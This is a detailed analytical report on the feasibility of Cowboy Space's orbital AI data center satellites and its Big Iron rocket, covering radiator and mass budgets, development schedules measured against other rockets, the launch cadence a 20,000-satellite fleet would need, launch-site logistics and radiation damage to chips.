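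The radiator's temperature matters as much. Turyshev calculates that a surface at 400 K emits 1.71 times as much heat as one at 350 K. The absorbed heat stays the same, so the net output nearly doubles and the radiator could shrink to about 1,300 square meters. Chips that could safely run that hot would help Cowboy Space's design more than any use of the rocket's skin.

Forethought is more optimistic because it assumes carbon fiber panels with coatings that emit infrared well and absorb little sunlight. Prototypes have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has deployed such a radiator at the scale of an orbital data center. Forethought also estimates that the cooling hardware would make up 2 to 5 percent of a data center's total cost. The share could be that low even if the hardware's mass were a problem, because the chips are so expensive.

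*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* proposes dividing the computers into small units, which avoids much of the difficulty. Each unit sheds about 2 kilowatts through a 2-by-3-meter radiator that weighs about 5 kilograms, and keeps its electronics at about 80 °C. Water can be the coolant because the chosen orbit has no eclipses, during which it could freeze. The heat travels only a short way, so the pipes and pumps can be small. A megawatt would take 500 units. Big Iron couldn't simply match their low radiator mass, because it would need heavy pipes to spread the heat of five dense racks over hundreds of square meters.

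Another proposal, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), uses the same panel to hold the solar cells and shed the chips' heat from one side, ideally at 20 to 30 °C and 370 watts per square meter. At that rate, a megawatt needs 2,700 square meters, which is less than the area of silicon cells that would power it. This design also avoids launching separate structures for the solar array and radiator, and it uses the largest surface on the satellite. Cowboy Space has instead chosen the rocket's hull as its radiator, which has less than a tenth of the wings' area, and racks that concentrate the heat in one place.

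Skeptics mostly doubt the engineering, and few dispute the physics. SatNews (2026) calls shedding a megawatt in a vacuum "not a trivial engineering exercise", and IBM points out that in many current designs the cooling system is at least as large as the computing hardware. Longest Path Search, by contrast, calls cooling "definitely doable". These views are compatible because a workable radiator can still be too heavy for a particular rocket.

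For Big Iron, the limit depends on how much of the satellite's mass can go to radiators. If they get a fifth of a 15-tonne satellite, or 3 tonnes, and the hull sheds 220 kilowatts, the radiators must shed about 260 watts per kilogram, counting the mass of their pipes and coolant. If the chips get a full megawatt, the radiators must shed about 340 watts per kilogram. Both figures are within Forethought's optimistic range but about 20 to 26 times what space-station-era radiators achieve.

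## Can the Big Iron rocket fly by the end of 2028?

Probably not. Big Iron's published size, thrust and lift fit together, so the rocket looks buildable. But Cowboy Space first said in May 2026 that it would build a rocket, which left 31 months until the end of 2028. Of the six comparable rockets below, three had flown by the end of 2025, and the fastest of them took 57 months from its announcement. A first attempt between 2030 and 2032 would be closer to what other companies have managed. (The rocket histories here are approximate where no source is named, and the masses and dates are calculations from stated assumptions.)

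### A rocket between Falcon 9 and New Glenn

Big Iron would be larger than SpaceX's Falcon 9 and smaller than New Glenn, the heavy rocket of Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin.

| | Falcon 9 | Big Iron | New Glenn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 70 m | 86 m | 98 m |
| Diameter | 3.7 m | 4.7 m | 7 m |
| First-stage engines | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Thrust per engine | 190,000 lb | 300,000 lb | 550,000 lb |
| Thrust at liftoff | 1.7 million lb | 2.7 million lb | 3.9 million lb |
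| Lift, landing the first stage | 17.5 tonnes to low orbit | over 15 tonnes to sun-synchronous orbit | 45 tonnes to low orbit |

A thrust of 2.7 million pounds could lift a rocket of about 900 tonnes with a third to spare, which is a normal margin. About 840 tonnes of that would be methane and liquid oxygen, which would fill about 58 meters of a tube 4.7 meters wide. The engines, the joint between the stages, the racks and the folded wings would have to fit in the remaining 28 meters, which is tight but reasonable.

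The lift figures in the table are for different orbits. The Earth's eastward spin doesn't help launch a rocket toward the pole, and Big Iron also has to climb to at least 700 kilometers. Together these require about 0.8 kilometers per second of extra speed, which reduces the total mass a rocket can put in orbit, including its empty upper stage, by a fifth to a quarter. Falcon 9's upper stage weighs about 4 tonnes, so the rocket's cargo capacity would fall from 17.5 tonnes in low orbit to about 13 in Big Iron's orbit. With nearly 60 percent more thrust than Falcon 9, Big Iron should be able to carry 15 tonnes.

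### What do the 15 tonnes include?

The drop from 20–25 tonnes in May to 15 tonnes in October may not be real, because the figures may measure different things. New Space Economy, citing TechCrunch, describes the May range as the mass of each satellite, but isstracker.pl, which reposted a SpaceNews interview with Bhatt, describes it as the payload the rocket could carry to orbit.

These figures agree if the 15 tonnes exclude the stage. A steel wall 25 meters long and 2 to 3 millimeters thick weighs 6 to 9 tonnes, and an engine with its plumbing adds 1.5 to 2 tonnes. The bare stage would then weigh about 8 to 11 tonnes, and adding the other 15 would bring the whole satellite to about 23 to 26 tonnes.

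The SpaceNews version fits too. Suppose the rocket could carry 22 tonnes of payload to a low orbit in addition to an 8-tonne stage. In the higher, near-polar orbit, that 30-tonne total would fall to about 23 tonnes, leaving 15 for the payload after subtracting the stage. So all of the published figures could describe one unchanged rocket.

The other reading is that the whole satellite weighs 15 tonnes. Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026) describes the upper stage as the payload, which gives this reading some support. But Falcon 9 could put about 17 tonnes in the same orbit, counting its own upper stage, so Big Iron would deliver less than Falcon 9 despite having far more thrust. The first reading is more likely, but nobody outside the company can tell which is right until it publishes the mass of the empty stage.

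The choice makes a large difference to the total mass. In the table, the light case uses the optimistic figures for solar wings and radiators from the previous two sections, while the heavy case uses figures for the space station's roll-out wings and Turyshev's radiators.

| Part | Light case | Heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| Five racks | 4 t | 9 t |
| Solar wings | 5 t | 17 t |
| Radiators, pipes and coolant | 3 t | 10 t |
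| Shielding, converters, batteries, lasers, thrusters | 1.5 t | 4 t |
| Ammonia for maneuvers | 1 t | 2 t |
| **Equipment** | **14.5 t** | **42 t** |
| Hull and tanks | 6 t | 9 t |
| Engine and plumbing | 1.5 t | 2 t |
| **Whole satellite** | **22 t** | **53 t** |

A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes as Nvidia sells it. The light case assumes Cowboy Space can reduce this to 0.8 tonnes by removing the cabinet and anything else needed only in a building. The shielding can be fairly light because the steel hull stops some radiation.

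In the light case, the equipment just fits within 15 tonnes if that limit excludes the stage. If the limit includes the stage, even the light satellite is 7 tonnes too heavy. Engineers usually reserve 20 to 30 percent of a spacecraft's mass at this point in a design, because parts tend to get heavier during development. The light case leaves 3 percent, and only if the stage is excluded. The company could respond to any weight gain by installing four racks instead of five, which would reduce computing capacity by a fifth but might keep the project on schedule.

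### How far along is the engine?

About 30 people built and tested the combustion chamber. If they needed only 90 days, as Woodburn reported, they worked fast, which suggests that the company has hired people who know how to make engines. Isstracker.pl names two of them: Warren Lamont, who led work on engines and boosters at Blue Origin, and Tyler Grinnell, a former director of launch operations at SpaceX.

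But a team can test an engine's chamber first, without the pumps, by feeding it propellant from high-pressure tanks on the test stand. In flight, a Clydesdale's pumps would have to deliver about 440 kilograms of propellant every second. Pumps are usually the hardest part of an engine to develop, because they spin very fast with liquid oxygen on one side and often hot gas on the other. Woodburn's report gives no thrust, pressure or duration for the chamber test, so it is hard to say how close the test came to flight conditions.

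The complete engine's firing in summer 2027 is meant to last as long as a real flight would need, according to Yaffe's slides. If it happens in August, 16 months will remain until the end of 2028. Other companies needed longer after that point:

- SpaceX fired the engine for the first Falcon 9 for a full flight's duration in November 2007. The rocket flew 31 months later, and by then the engine had already flown on the smaller Falcon 1.
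- Rocket Lab first fired the engine for its Neutron rocket in August 2024. More than two years later, Neutron was still not in service.
- Blue Origin first fired its BE-4 engine in October 2017. It took 75 months to reach space, on another company's rocket.

If Cowboy Space developed Big Iron at Falcon 9's pace, the rocket would reach the launch pad in about March 2030. Before then, the company would have to build and test at least ten flight engines, fire the complete first stage on a stand, qualify an upper stage unlike any other, and rehearse fueling at the launch site.

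The company also needs a launch site. As of June, it had not secured one or started work on its test and production facilities. Woodburn writes that the team designed Big Iron for existing infrastructure, so the company may be able to convert an old pad. It can take years to prepare a pad, even an old one. SpaceX got a former Air Force Titan pad in Florida in 2007 and launched the first Falcon 9 from it in 2010. Rocket Lab chose its site in Virginia in early 2022 and opened the pad in August 2025. Pads can also be expensive. A news item listed with SatNews' *Cowboy Space Built a Rocket Because It Couldn’t Find One* (2026) reports a $150 million Pentagon loan guarantee for the startup Stoke Space's second Florida pad.

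The company's size is another constraint. In June it had about 45 employees, who were also working on lasers, solar cells and satellites. SpaceX had around 160 when it started on Falcon 9 and over 1,000 when the rocket flew. Cowboy Space has presumably grown since June, because the chamber team alone would have been two-thirds of the June staff. It would still need to grow several times over while designing the rocket.

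### "Almost a year ahead" of what?

Yaffe told Woodburn in October that the company was "almost a year ahead of schedule". Woodburn didn't report which schedule Yaffe meant, and the claim doesn't match the June slides.

A chamber test normally comes before the complete engine's firing, so it must have been planned for before summer 2027. But if the October test was almost a year early, it would have been planned for around September 2027, after the engine's firing. The lead is therefore probably relative to an older or internal plan. It could also refer to the chamber alone, if the company had expected to spend much longer on it.

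The launch date has not moved either. If the whole rocket were a year ahead of schedule, it could first fly in late 2027. The target date for the Reason-2 computing satellite has, if anything, become less specific. The target given in May was early 2027, which became the first half of 2027 in June and just 2027 in October.

According to the June slides, Cowboy Space took a little under two and a half years to get from nothing to the launch of Reason-1. The 2028 date allows hardly any more time than that to develop a new orbital rocket and a kind of satellite nobody has built.

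### How long other rockets took

Big Iron's development time is counted from May 2026, when *Cowboy Space To Build Launch Vehicles, Orbiting AI Data Centers* (Reim) reported the new plan. The company may have begun some of the work privately before then, but the same is true of most rockets. The table compares Big Iron with six other rockets, with delays measured from the first date each company gave.

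| Rocket | Announced | First orbital attempt | Time | Delay | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | Sept. 2005 | June 2010 | 4.7 years | 3 years | $300 million |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance) | April 2015 | Jan. 2024 | 8.7 years | over 4 years | $967 million pledged by the Air Force, plus company money |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | Sept. 2016 | Jan. 2025 | 8.3 years | over 4 years | over $2.5 billion |
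| Neutron (Rocket Lab) | March 2021 | late 2026 at the earliest | over 5 years | about 2 years or more | about $360 million by the end of 2025 |
| Terran R (Relativity Space) | June 2021 | late 2026 at the earliest | over 5 years | about 2 years or more | over $1.3 billion raised, for two rockets |
| Nova (Stoke Space) | Oct. 2023 | early 2027 (target) | over 3 years | over 1 year | $1 billion in its latest round |
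| Big Iron | May 2026 | late 2028 (target) | 2.6 years | none yet | $365 million raised, for everything |

Their status in late 2026 is not encouraging. Falcon 9 flies constantly, but SpaceX is phasing it out. Foust reports that New Glenn has been out of service since a pad explosion in May and should return early in 2027. Vulcan failed in November on its first mission in nine months. In early November, Rocket Lab was still working to bring Neutron into service, according to a video transcript in *Building, Testing, Flying* (SunkenCiv, 2026). Terran R had a target of late 2026 after an earlier redesign. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) reports that Stoke has set early 2027 for Nova's first launch.

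If Big Iron took as long as Falcon 9 to reach its first flight, it would fly in early 2031. The three rockets that have completed a first flight took 7.2 years on average, which would put Big Iron's in 2033. That average is probably too pessimistic, because one late engine, the BE-4, delayed both Vulcan and New Glenn.

Smaller rockets slip as well. NewSpace Index's *Newspace launchers timeline 2024 12 31* (2024) and *Newspace launchers timeline 2026 07 31* (2026) list the planned first flights of small launchers. Of seven rockets with dates in both lists, three kept their date, three slipped by a year and one, Tundra, slipped from 2025 to 2028. On average, their first flights slipped by about 10 months in the 19 months between the lists.

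Cowboy Space could also run short of money. SpaceX developed Falcon 9 very cheaply, for $300 million, but that is about $450 million in 2026 prices, more than Cowboy Space has raised for its rocket, satellites and lasers combined. By the end of 2025, Rocket Lab had spent about as much on its Neutron rocket as Cowboy Space has raised in total. Cowboy Space will therefore almost certainly need another large investment before the first launch, and an engine delay could make that investment harder to get.

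### Would a simple, single-purpose rocket be faster?

Cowboy Space has two replies to this record. First, Big Iron follows proven designs, with nine engines on the first stage and one on the second, common propellants, and a steel body. Second, it has "a dedicated payload", as Yaffe's slides put it. A commercial rocket has to suit customers with different satellites, orbits and vibration limits, while Big Iron would mostly carry one satellite to one kind of orbit, so the team could drop a lot of options and paperwork.

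The best evidence that a schedule like Cowboy Space's is possible comes from Zhuque-3, a rocket by the Chinese company LandSpace. It looks a lot like Big Iron, with a stainless steel body 4.5 meters wide and nine methane engines. LandSpace presented it in November 2023, and it reached orbit on its first flight 25 months later, in December 2025. However, Cowboy Space has copied the rocket's layout but does not have its engine. LandSpace had been building rockets since 2015 and had already flown an earlier version of the engine on its smaller Zhuque-2, which reached orbit in 2023.

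The American cases are similar. Falcon 9 had a simple design and an engine that had already flown, but it was still three years late. United Launch Alliance had decades of experience and based Vulcan's upper stage on an existing one, but it had to wait for a new engine. A proven layout removes some design choices, but each company still has to get its own pumps, tanks and software working. In January 2026, a first-stage tank for Rocket Lab's Neutron burst in a pressure test, even though the company had been launching a smaller rocket for years.

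AST SpaceMobile, which provides broadband from orbit to ordinary phones, is also planning its own rocket but has chosen to buy the engines. It wants to start flying the rocket, Blacklift, in 2028, according to Wall (2026), in *AST SpaceMobile announces new 'Blacklift' rocket, targets 2028 launch debut*. Like Big Iron, Blacklift will carry only its owner's satellites. AST is paying the rocket company Firefly Aerospace $1.3 billion for an engine license, engines for the first three rockets and engineering help, and it plans to launch from an existing pad. Even so, Foust doubts that AST will meet its schedule. Cowboy Space has less than a third of what AST is paying Firefly and intends to develop its own engine, and Bhatt told SpaceNews in May, "We're building everything in-house."

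A dedicated payload also creates work. On most first flights, the upper stage has to run for about an hour and the cargo can be a block of metal. Big Iron's upper stage has to carry its payload inside its own structure, then unfold and operate for years. The satellite team's radiator and the rocket team's tank wall can't be finished separately, so a delay in one delays the other. If the upper stage used a single Clydesdale at full thrust to carry a 23-tonne satellite, acceleration would reach nearly six times normal gravity just before the engine shut down. The company would have to throttle the engine down or strengthen the racks, which Nvidia designed to stand on a floor.

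Cowboy Space can make the first flight easier by not trying to land the booster. Big Iron can reach orbit without a reusable first stage, although it needs one to build a fleet. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, five and a half years after the rocket's debut.

### Would the first flight reach orbit?

Falcon 9, Vulcan and New Glenn all reached orbit on their first flights, but Big Iron's odds are worse than that record suggests. SpaceX had already learned from Falcon 1, which failed three times before it succeeded, and United Launch Alliance had flown Atlas and Delta rockets for years.

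Cowboy Space has never launched a rocket, so its chances have to be judged from other companies' first orbital rockets. Between 2006 and 2025, eight US companies tried to reach orbit for the first time: SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL, Relativity and Blue Origin. Only Blue Origin succeeded on its first attempt, after more than 20 years of work and with funding from one of the world's richest people. Rocket Lab's flight was going well until faulty ground equipment led safety officers to end it, and most of the eight were building small rockets on small budgets. Even so, one success in eight suggests that Big Iron's first flight would more likely fail than reach orbit.

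Later flights can fail too. Foust reports that on New Glenn's most recent launch, a fault in the upper stage left an AST satellite in an orbit too low for it to be saved. Such a fault would be worse for Big Iron than for most rockets, because its upper stage is also the satellite.

The company therefore has to decide whether to risk a working data center on the first launch. In May, Bhatt planned for that launch to carry a complete one-megawatt data center. Dummy weights in place of the racks would be cheaper to lose and quicker to prepare, and the flight would test the engines, tanks and guidance just as well. But then Cowboy Space would end 2028 with a tested rocket at best, and its first megawatt of computing would not fly until the second launch.

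## How often would the rocket have to fly?

About 11 times a day, if Cowboy Space wants to keep 20,000 satellites running and each lasts five years. No rocket has come close to that. SpaceX set the record in 2025 with 165 Falcon 9 launches, or one every 53 hours. At that rate, Big Iron could maintain 825 satellites, about 4 percent of the planned constellation. (Figures without a named source are approximate or are calculations from stated assumptions.)

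### From satellites to launches

Each Big Iron carries one satellite, so 20,000 satellites need 20,000 successful launches. Spread over ten years, that is 2,000 a year, or 5.5 a day. But if satellites last only five years, the first ones will stop working halfway through the build-out, and the fleet will level off at 10,000. To have 20,000 working at once, the company has to launch 20,000 within a single satellite lifetime.

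The number of launches needed to maintain a fleet is:

launches per year = N ÷ (L × s)

- N is the number of working satellites.
- L is how long a satellite works, in years.
- s is the share of launches that end with a working satellite in orbit.

With N = 20,000, L = 5 and s = 1, the rocket would have to fly 4,000 times a year, or once every 2 hours and 11 minutes.

| Satellite life | Every launch succeeds | 95 percent succeed | 90 percent succeed |
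|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6,667 a year (18 a day) | 7,018 | 7,407 |
| 5 years | 4,000 a year (11 a day) | 4,211 | 4,444 |
| 7 years | 2,857 a year (8 a day) | 3,008 | 3,175 |
| 10 years | 2,000 a year (5.5 a day) | 2,105 | 2,222 |

The number of launches depends much more on how long the satellites last than on the failure rate. If they lasted ten years instead of five, the company would need half as many launches, while cutting failures from 10 percent to zero would save only a tenth of the launches. Launching one 2 MW satellite would also replace two launches, but the mass estimates for Big Iron leave little room for that much power.

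### How often do rockets fly now?

The US Transportation Department counted 329 commercial launches worldwide in 2025, 217 of them American (Novelly, 2026, *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*). The worldwide figure is close to the total for all orbital launches that year, so it seems to include government missions. Space Daily's *The United States recorded 178 rocket launches in 2025* (2026) gives a lower American total. The department's figure probably also includes suborbital flights and launches from abroad that need a US license.

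The pace has dropped since then. The world made 286 orbital launches by December 5, 2026, or about 310 at a full-year rate. Falcon 9 had flown 128 times by December 7, according to Wall's *SpaceX launches 32 internet satellites to orbit* (2026). US-licensed launches also fell in the fiscal year that ended in September, according to SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026 as Bottlenecks Drive High-Density Satellite Design* (2026). New Space Economy counted a record 204 licensed operations the year before.

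The decline is weak evidence against high launch rates, because SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9 in favor of its larger rocket, Starship. In November, for the first time in four years, SpaceX launched none of its Starlink internet satellites on Falcon 9 (Wall, 2026, *A vision of the future*). But the decline still means that the world's launch industry is currently moving away from the rate Cowboy Space needs.

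Official forecasts are also far below that rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries, and its high forecast is nearly 4,300 in total from fiscal 2026 to 2036, the space writer Leonard David reports. Cowboy Space would need almost that many launches every year. In May 2026, an FAA official expected the next 1,000 launches and reentries to take four or five years, according to Aerospace America (2026). Big Iron would have to launch 1,000 times in three months.

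The government's goals are much higher than its forecast. US policy calls for more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an official expectation of 10,000 by 2035. Both figures include reentries, so the number of launches alone would be smaller.

The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, estimated that the largest rockets might have to fly many thousands of times a year if companies build all the space data centers they have proposed. Ex Terra JSC's *U.S. Launch Capacity Could Fall Short as Satellite Demand Surges* gives the top of the group's range as 7,000 launches a year. No company can yet launch anywhere near that often.

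### How fast could the launch rate grow?

If Big Iron flies once in 2028, as the company plans, and its launches then double every year, the total passes 20,000 in 2042. If they triple every year, the total passes 20,000 in 2037. The table compares both cases with SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, which share most of their parts.

| Year of service | Falcon launches | Big Iron, doubling | Big Iron, tripling |
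|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (2010) | 1 (2028) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 (2011) | 2 (2029) | 3 |
| 3 | 2 (2012) | 4 (2030) | 9 |
| 4 | 3 (2013) | 8 (2031) | 27 |
| 5 | 6 (2014) | 16 (2032) | 81 |
| 6 | 7 (2015) | 32 (2033) | 243 |
| 7 | 8 (2016) | 64 (2034) | 729 |
| 8 | 18 (2017) | 128 (2035) | 2,187 |
| 9 | 21 (2018) | 256 (2036) | 6,561 |
| 10 | 13 (2019) | 512 (2037) | 19,683 |
| 11 | 26 (2020) | 1,024 (2038) | |
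| 12 | 31 (2021) | 2,048 (2039) | |
| 13 | 61 (2022) | 4,096 (2040) | |
| 14 | 96 (2023) | 8,192 (2041) | |
| 15 | 134 (2024) | 16,384 (2042) | |
| 16 | 165 (2025) | | |
| 17 | 131 (2026, to December 7) | | |

The last steps in both cases are unrealistic, because the company would have no reason to launch 16,000 or 19,000 satellites in one year and then cut back to 4,000. If launches doubled until they reached 4,000 a year and then stayed there, the fleet would reach 20,000 working satellites at the end of 2044. If launches tripled instead, it would reach that size at the end of 2040.

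Falcon launches grew by an average of 34 percent a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling about every 28 months. Annual launches at least doubled only in 2014, 2017 and 2020, and almost exactly doubled in 2022. If Big Iron launched once in 2028 and its annual launches then grew by 34 percent a year, its total would pass 20,000 in the late 2050s.

Launches of Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket grew somewhat faster, from one in 2017 to 21 in 2025, or 46 percent a year. They tripled in the second year and doubled in the third, but then stayed at six or seven a year until 2021. Vulcan, a much larger rocket, flew twice in 2024 and only once in 2025. Going from one launch to two is easy, but no orbital rocket has kept doubling its annual launches for ten years, and Big Iron would have to do so for twelve.

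Cowboy Space has an advantage over most launch companies because it would never have to wait for a customer's satellite. SpaceX had the same advantage after 2019, when it began launching Starlink in large numbers, and its launches grew by 53 percent a year until 2025. If Big Iron's launches grew that fast from the start, they would reach 4,000 a year around 2048.

### A new upper stage every two hours

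The newsletter writer escv argues in *SpaceX Is Designing a Launch Pad for a Starship Every 60 Minutes* that a launch system can fly only as often as its slowest step allows. For Big Iron, that step is probably building upper stages, because every flight needs a new one.

At 4,000 launches a year, the factory would have to finish 11 upper stages a day. SpaceX also uses a new upper stage for every Falcon 9 flight, so it needed about 165 in 2025. Cowboy Space would need 24 times as many, and each would include a data center, a radiator and folded solar wings. Boeing and Airbus together delivered about 1,400 airliners in 2025, about a third of the number of upper stages Cowboy Space would need each year.

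The company would also need a lot of factory space. If each stage took 60 days to assemble and test, about 660 would be in the factory at any time. Each would be 25 meters long and 4.7 meters wide, so laid side by side they would cover nearly three times the floor area of the company's plant in Kent, before adding room for workers or machines. The company would also have to move 11 stages a day to the launch sites, and any that went by road would be very wide loads.

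SpaceX hopes to avoid this problem by reusing Starship's upper stage. In November 2026 it caught one at the launch site for the first time, but Foust notes that it has not yet reflown one. Cowboy Space can't reuse its upper stage because it wants the stage to stay in orbit.

### Boosters and engines

The first stage is easier because it can be reused. The company needs enough boosters to cover the number of launches per day multiplied by the days between each booster's flights. SpaceX's fastest turnaround for a Falcon booster is about nine days, and a month or more is normal. Big Iron would need about 100 boosters at the record pace and about 330 if each flew once a month.

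Landing at sea adds to the turnaround time. If a landing ship takes four days to sail out, catch a booster and return, 11 launches a day would require 44 ships. SpaceX has built its launch record with three. Cowboy Space could land boosters near the pad instead, but the extra propellant needed to fly back would reduce what the rocket can carry.

The current version of Falcon 9 has failed to land about once in 110 attempts. At 4,000 flights a year, the same failure rate would destroy about 36 boosters annually.

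Cowboy Space would have to build many engines even if it reused its boosters. The most-used Falcon booster has flown 37 times. If every Big Iron booster lasted that long, the company would wear out about 108 boosters a year, with 972 engines. Each upper stage needs another engine, for a total of about 5,000 a year, or 14 a day. SpaceX has built Raptor engines for Starship at a rate of roughly one a day. Most of Cowboy Space's engines would go into upper stages, so making the boosters last longer would save relatively few.

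### How many launches would each pad have to handle?

Cowboy Space plans to reach a high launch rate by building its own launch sites, which it now calls Trailheads. In May it was planning "dedicated launch sites", according to *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*. Nexithon Technologies writes that the company wants to fly multiple times a day from Trailheads with about four pads each. Nexithon cites Wall's October report on the rocket for the launch rate.

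"Multiple times a day" could apply to each site or to the whole company. If each Trailhead had three launches a day, each pad would be used once every 32 hours, and four sites would be enough for the full fleet. If the whole company had three launches a day, that would be about 1,100 a year, enough to maintain only 5,500 satellites.

The table shows how often each pad would have to launch to reach 4,000 a year.

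| Trailheads | Pads | Launches per pad per year | Time between launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| 4 | 16 | 250 | 35 hours |
| 10 | 40 | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 18 | 72 | 56 | 6.6 days |

The last row is close to what SpaceX did in 2025, when it launched 165 times from three pads, an average of 55 per pad. Launches from a single pad can be more frequent than that for a short time. In January 2025, SpaceX launched twice from its California pad in just under three days. On November 29, 2026, it made two launches in under 13 hours, according to *SpaceX launches classified Space Force mission on 2nd leg of spaceflight doubleheader* (Wall, 2026). Cowboy Space would have to make about six launches in the same time, every day.

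The choice of orbit makes this harder, because a rocket has to launch when the Earth's rotation carries its pad under the plane of the target orbit. For a dawn-dusk orbit, that happens twice a day, around dawn and dusk. If the company accepts orbits up to 7.5 degrees from the ideal alignment with the Sun, each opportunity lasts about an hour. A pad could then launch at most twice a day, unless crews could prepare the next rocket within that hour. One Trailhead would be limited to eight launches a day, and the single-site case in the table would be impossible. A site that can launch only southward would get both opportunities only if the fleet used both kinds of dawn-dusk orbit.

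The rockets also need a safe path north or south, over open water or almost empty land, and few places in the US have one. Existing bases might not have enough spare capacity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Launch Boom* (2026) reports that Cape Canaveral, the busiest US launch site, needs more construction before it can handle more launches.

SpaceX's plans for Louisiana suggest what a very busy launch site might involve. Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets that carried astronauts* (2026) describes a planned 125,000-acre Starship site that would cost $100 billion and eventually handle thousands of launches a year. Starship is far larger than Big Iron, so Trailheads should cost less. But even 1 percent of that budget would be more than Cowboy Space has raised.

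### Propellant, airspace and weather

Each launch would use about 840 tonnes of propellant, roughly 180 of methane and 660 of liquid oxygen. If a tanker truck carries 20 tonnes, that is 42 truckloads per launch, or about 460 a day for the full program. Officials at existing launch sites are already worried about truck traffic. One in Florida told The Space Review that a switch to methane rockets could bring thousands of trucks through the gates every day, and the base is now looking at a pipeline.

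Propellant would probably not limit the program for long. Launching 4,000 times a year would take methane equal to about 0.1 percent of annual US natural gas production, and a Trailhead could make its own liquid oxygen from air. But the company would have to build the necessary plants and pipelines before the launch rate rose.

Airspace is harder to expand. Before each launch, the FAA keeps aircraft away from areas where debris could fall. News Radio KOTA's *Trump to transform spaceflight from spectacle to status quo targeting 3 launches* (2026) reports that even the 2030 goal of about three launches and reentries a day would reshape airspace corridors and air traffic control. Big Iron alone would make nearly four times as many flights, most of them around dawn and dusk. Rockets launched in quick succession could share a closure, but a delay to one could hold up the rest.

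Crews also have to stay clear of a fueled rocket, which can stop work on neighboring pads. A rule the government proposed in December 2026 may help a little. It would leave launch company workers out of a required estimate of the harm that falling debris could cause, Novelly reports. The company would still have to protect its own staff.

Bad weather would seriously disrupt the schedule because each pad has only two launch opportunities a day. If clouds or high winds ruled out one in five, Cowboy Space would have to plan almost 14 launches a day to make 11. Using sites in different climates would make it less likely that weather stopped every launch at once.

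### What happens after a failure?

At this rate, even a very reliable rocket would fail often. The current version of Falcon 9 has lost one mission in about 650 flights. With the same record, Big Iron would lose six missions a year. When Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, it stayed on the ground for about 15 days while SpaceX found and fixed the cause. Six pauses of that length would take up three months of every year, and Big Iron would have to make nearly 15 launches a day in the other nine months to catch up.

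The company would therefore need either a much more reliable rocket or permission to keep flying while it investigated a failure, as airlines usually do after a crash. Regulators might allow that for a rocket with thousands of successful flights, especially if its route were over empty ocean. They are much less likely to allow it in the first few years, when the company would be trying to double its launch rate and failures would be more common.

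### What would smaller fleets need?

Cowboy Space could operate a much smaller constellation, because each satellite is a complete data center. The table assumes a five-year life and no failures. The column for Falcon's pace uses the actual Falcon launches from 2010 onward, shifted to start in 2028.

| Working satellites | Power | New satellites a year | Pads at SpaceX's 2025 rate | Date if launches double yearly | Date at Falcon's pace |
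|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 MW | 2 | 1 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 100 | 100 MW | 20 | 1 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 1,000 | 1 GW | 200 | 4 | about 2037 | after 2043 |
| 20,000 | 20 GW | 4,000 | 73 | 2042 | far later |

If the first flight slips to 2031, as other rockets' histories suggest it might, each of these dates moves back by three years.

Ten satellites would be a realistic goal for a new rocket company. Two launches a year would maintain them, and the company could build the upper stages almost by hand. But the fleet would supply a fifth as much power as the 50 MW ground facility in Yaffe's example, so it would better suit customers who have a special reason to compute in orbit than those who just want a lot of computing.

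A hundred satellites would equal two such facilities and need 20 launches a year, a rate SpaceX first reached with Falcon in 2018. Cowboy Space would need a reusable booster, a production line and probably one busy launch pad. This is a demanding goal for the 2030s, but other companies have flown rockets that often.

A fleet of 1,000 satellites, 5 percent of the number Cowboy Space has asked to fly, would need 200 launches a year, more than Falcon's record of 165. One Trailhead with four pads could handle that at SpaceX's 2025 rate. The factory would have to finish about four upper stages a week, while SpaceX built about three a week for Falcon 9 that year.

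## How long would the computers last, and what work could they do?

Most of a satellite's chips could probably run for five years, although radiation would cause errors every day and nobody could replace the chips that broke. By then, new chips would do several times as much work with the same power. The satellites would suit AI that answers users' requests, because each satellite can do that alone. They would be a poor place to train a very large model, which takes thousands of closely linked chips. (Figures without a named source are approximate or are calculations from stated assumptions.)

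### What radiation does to chips

Fast protons and heavier particles constantly hit satellites in low orbit. A single particle can crash a processor or flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. Engineers call this a single-event effect, and a restart usually fixes it. Radiation also slowly damages chips, as charge builds up in their insulating layers until the transistors stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads.

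Both problems are worse at 700 to 1,000 kilometers than at the International Space Station's height of about 420 kilometers. The Earth's magnetic field traps protons in a belt that comes lowest over the South Atlantic. The station passes through only the bottom of the belt, where thin air removes many of the protons, but higher satellites pass through denser parts. Cowboy Space's orbit also crosses the polar regions, where the magnetic field gives less protection from solar storms and cosmic rays.

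*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, a proposal for clusters of computing satellites at about 650 kilometers. It estimates that electronics behind 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive a dose of 150 rads a year. The dose would roughly double at 800 kilometers and be four to five times as high at 1,000. The last column of the table uses 2,000 rads, the dose at which the memory in Google's chips began to show irregularities in tests.

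| Height | Dose per year | Dose in five years | Time to reach 2,000 rads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 km (Google) | 150 rads | 750 rads | 13 years |
| 800 km | 300 rads | 1,500 rads | 7 years |
| 1,000 km | 700 rads | 3,500 rads | 3 years |

Cowboy Space therefore has a reason to stay in the lower part of its range, even though a higher orbit has fewer eclipses.

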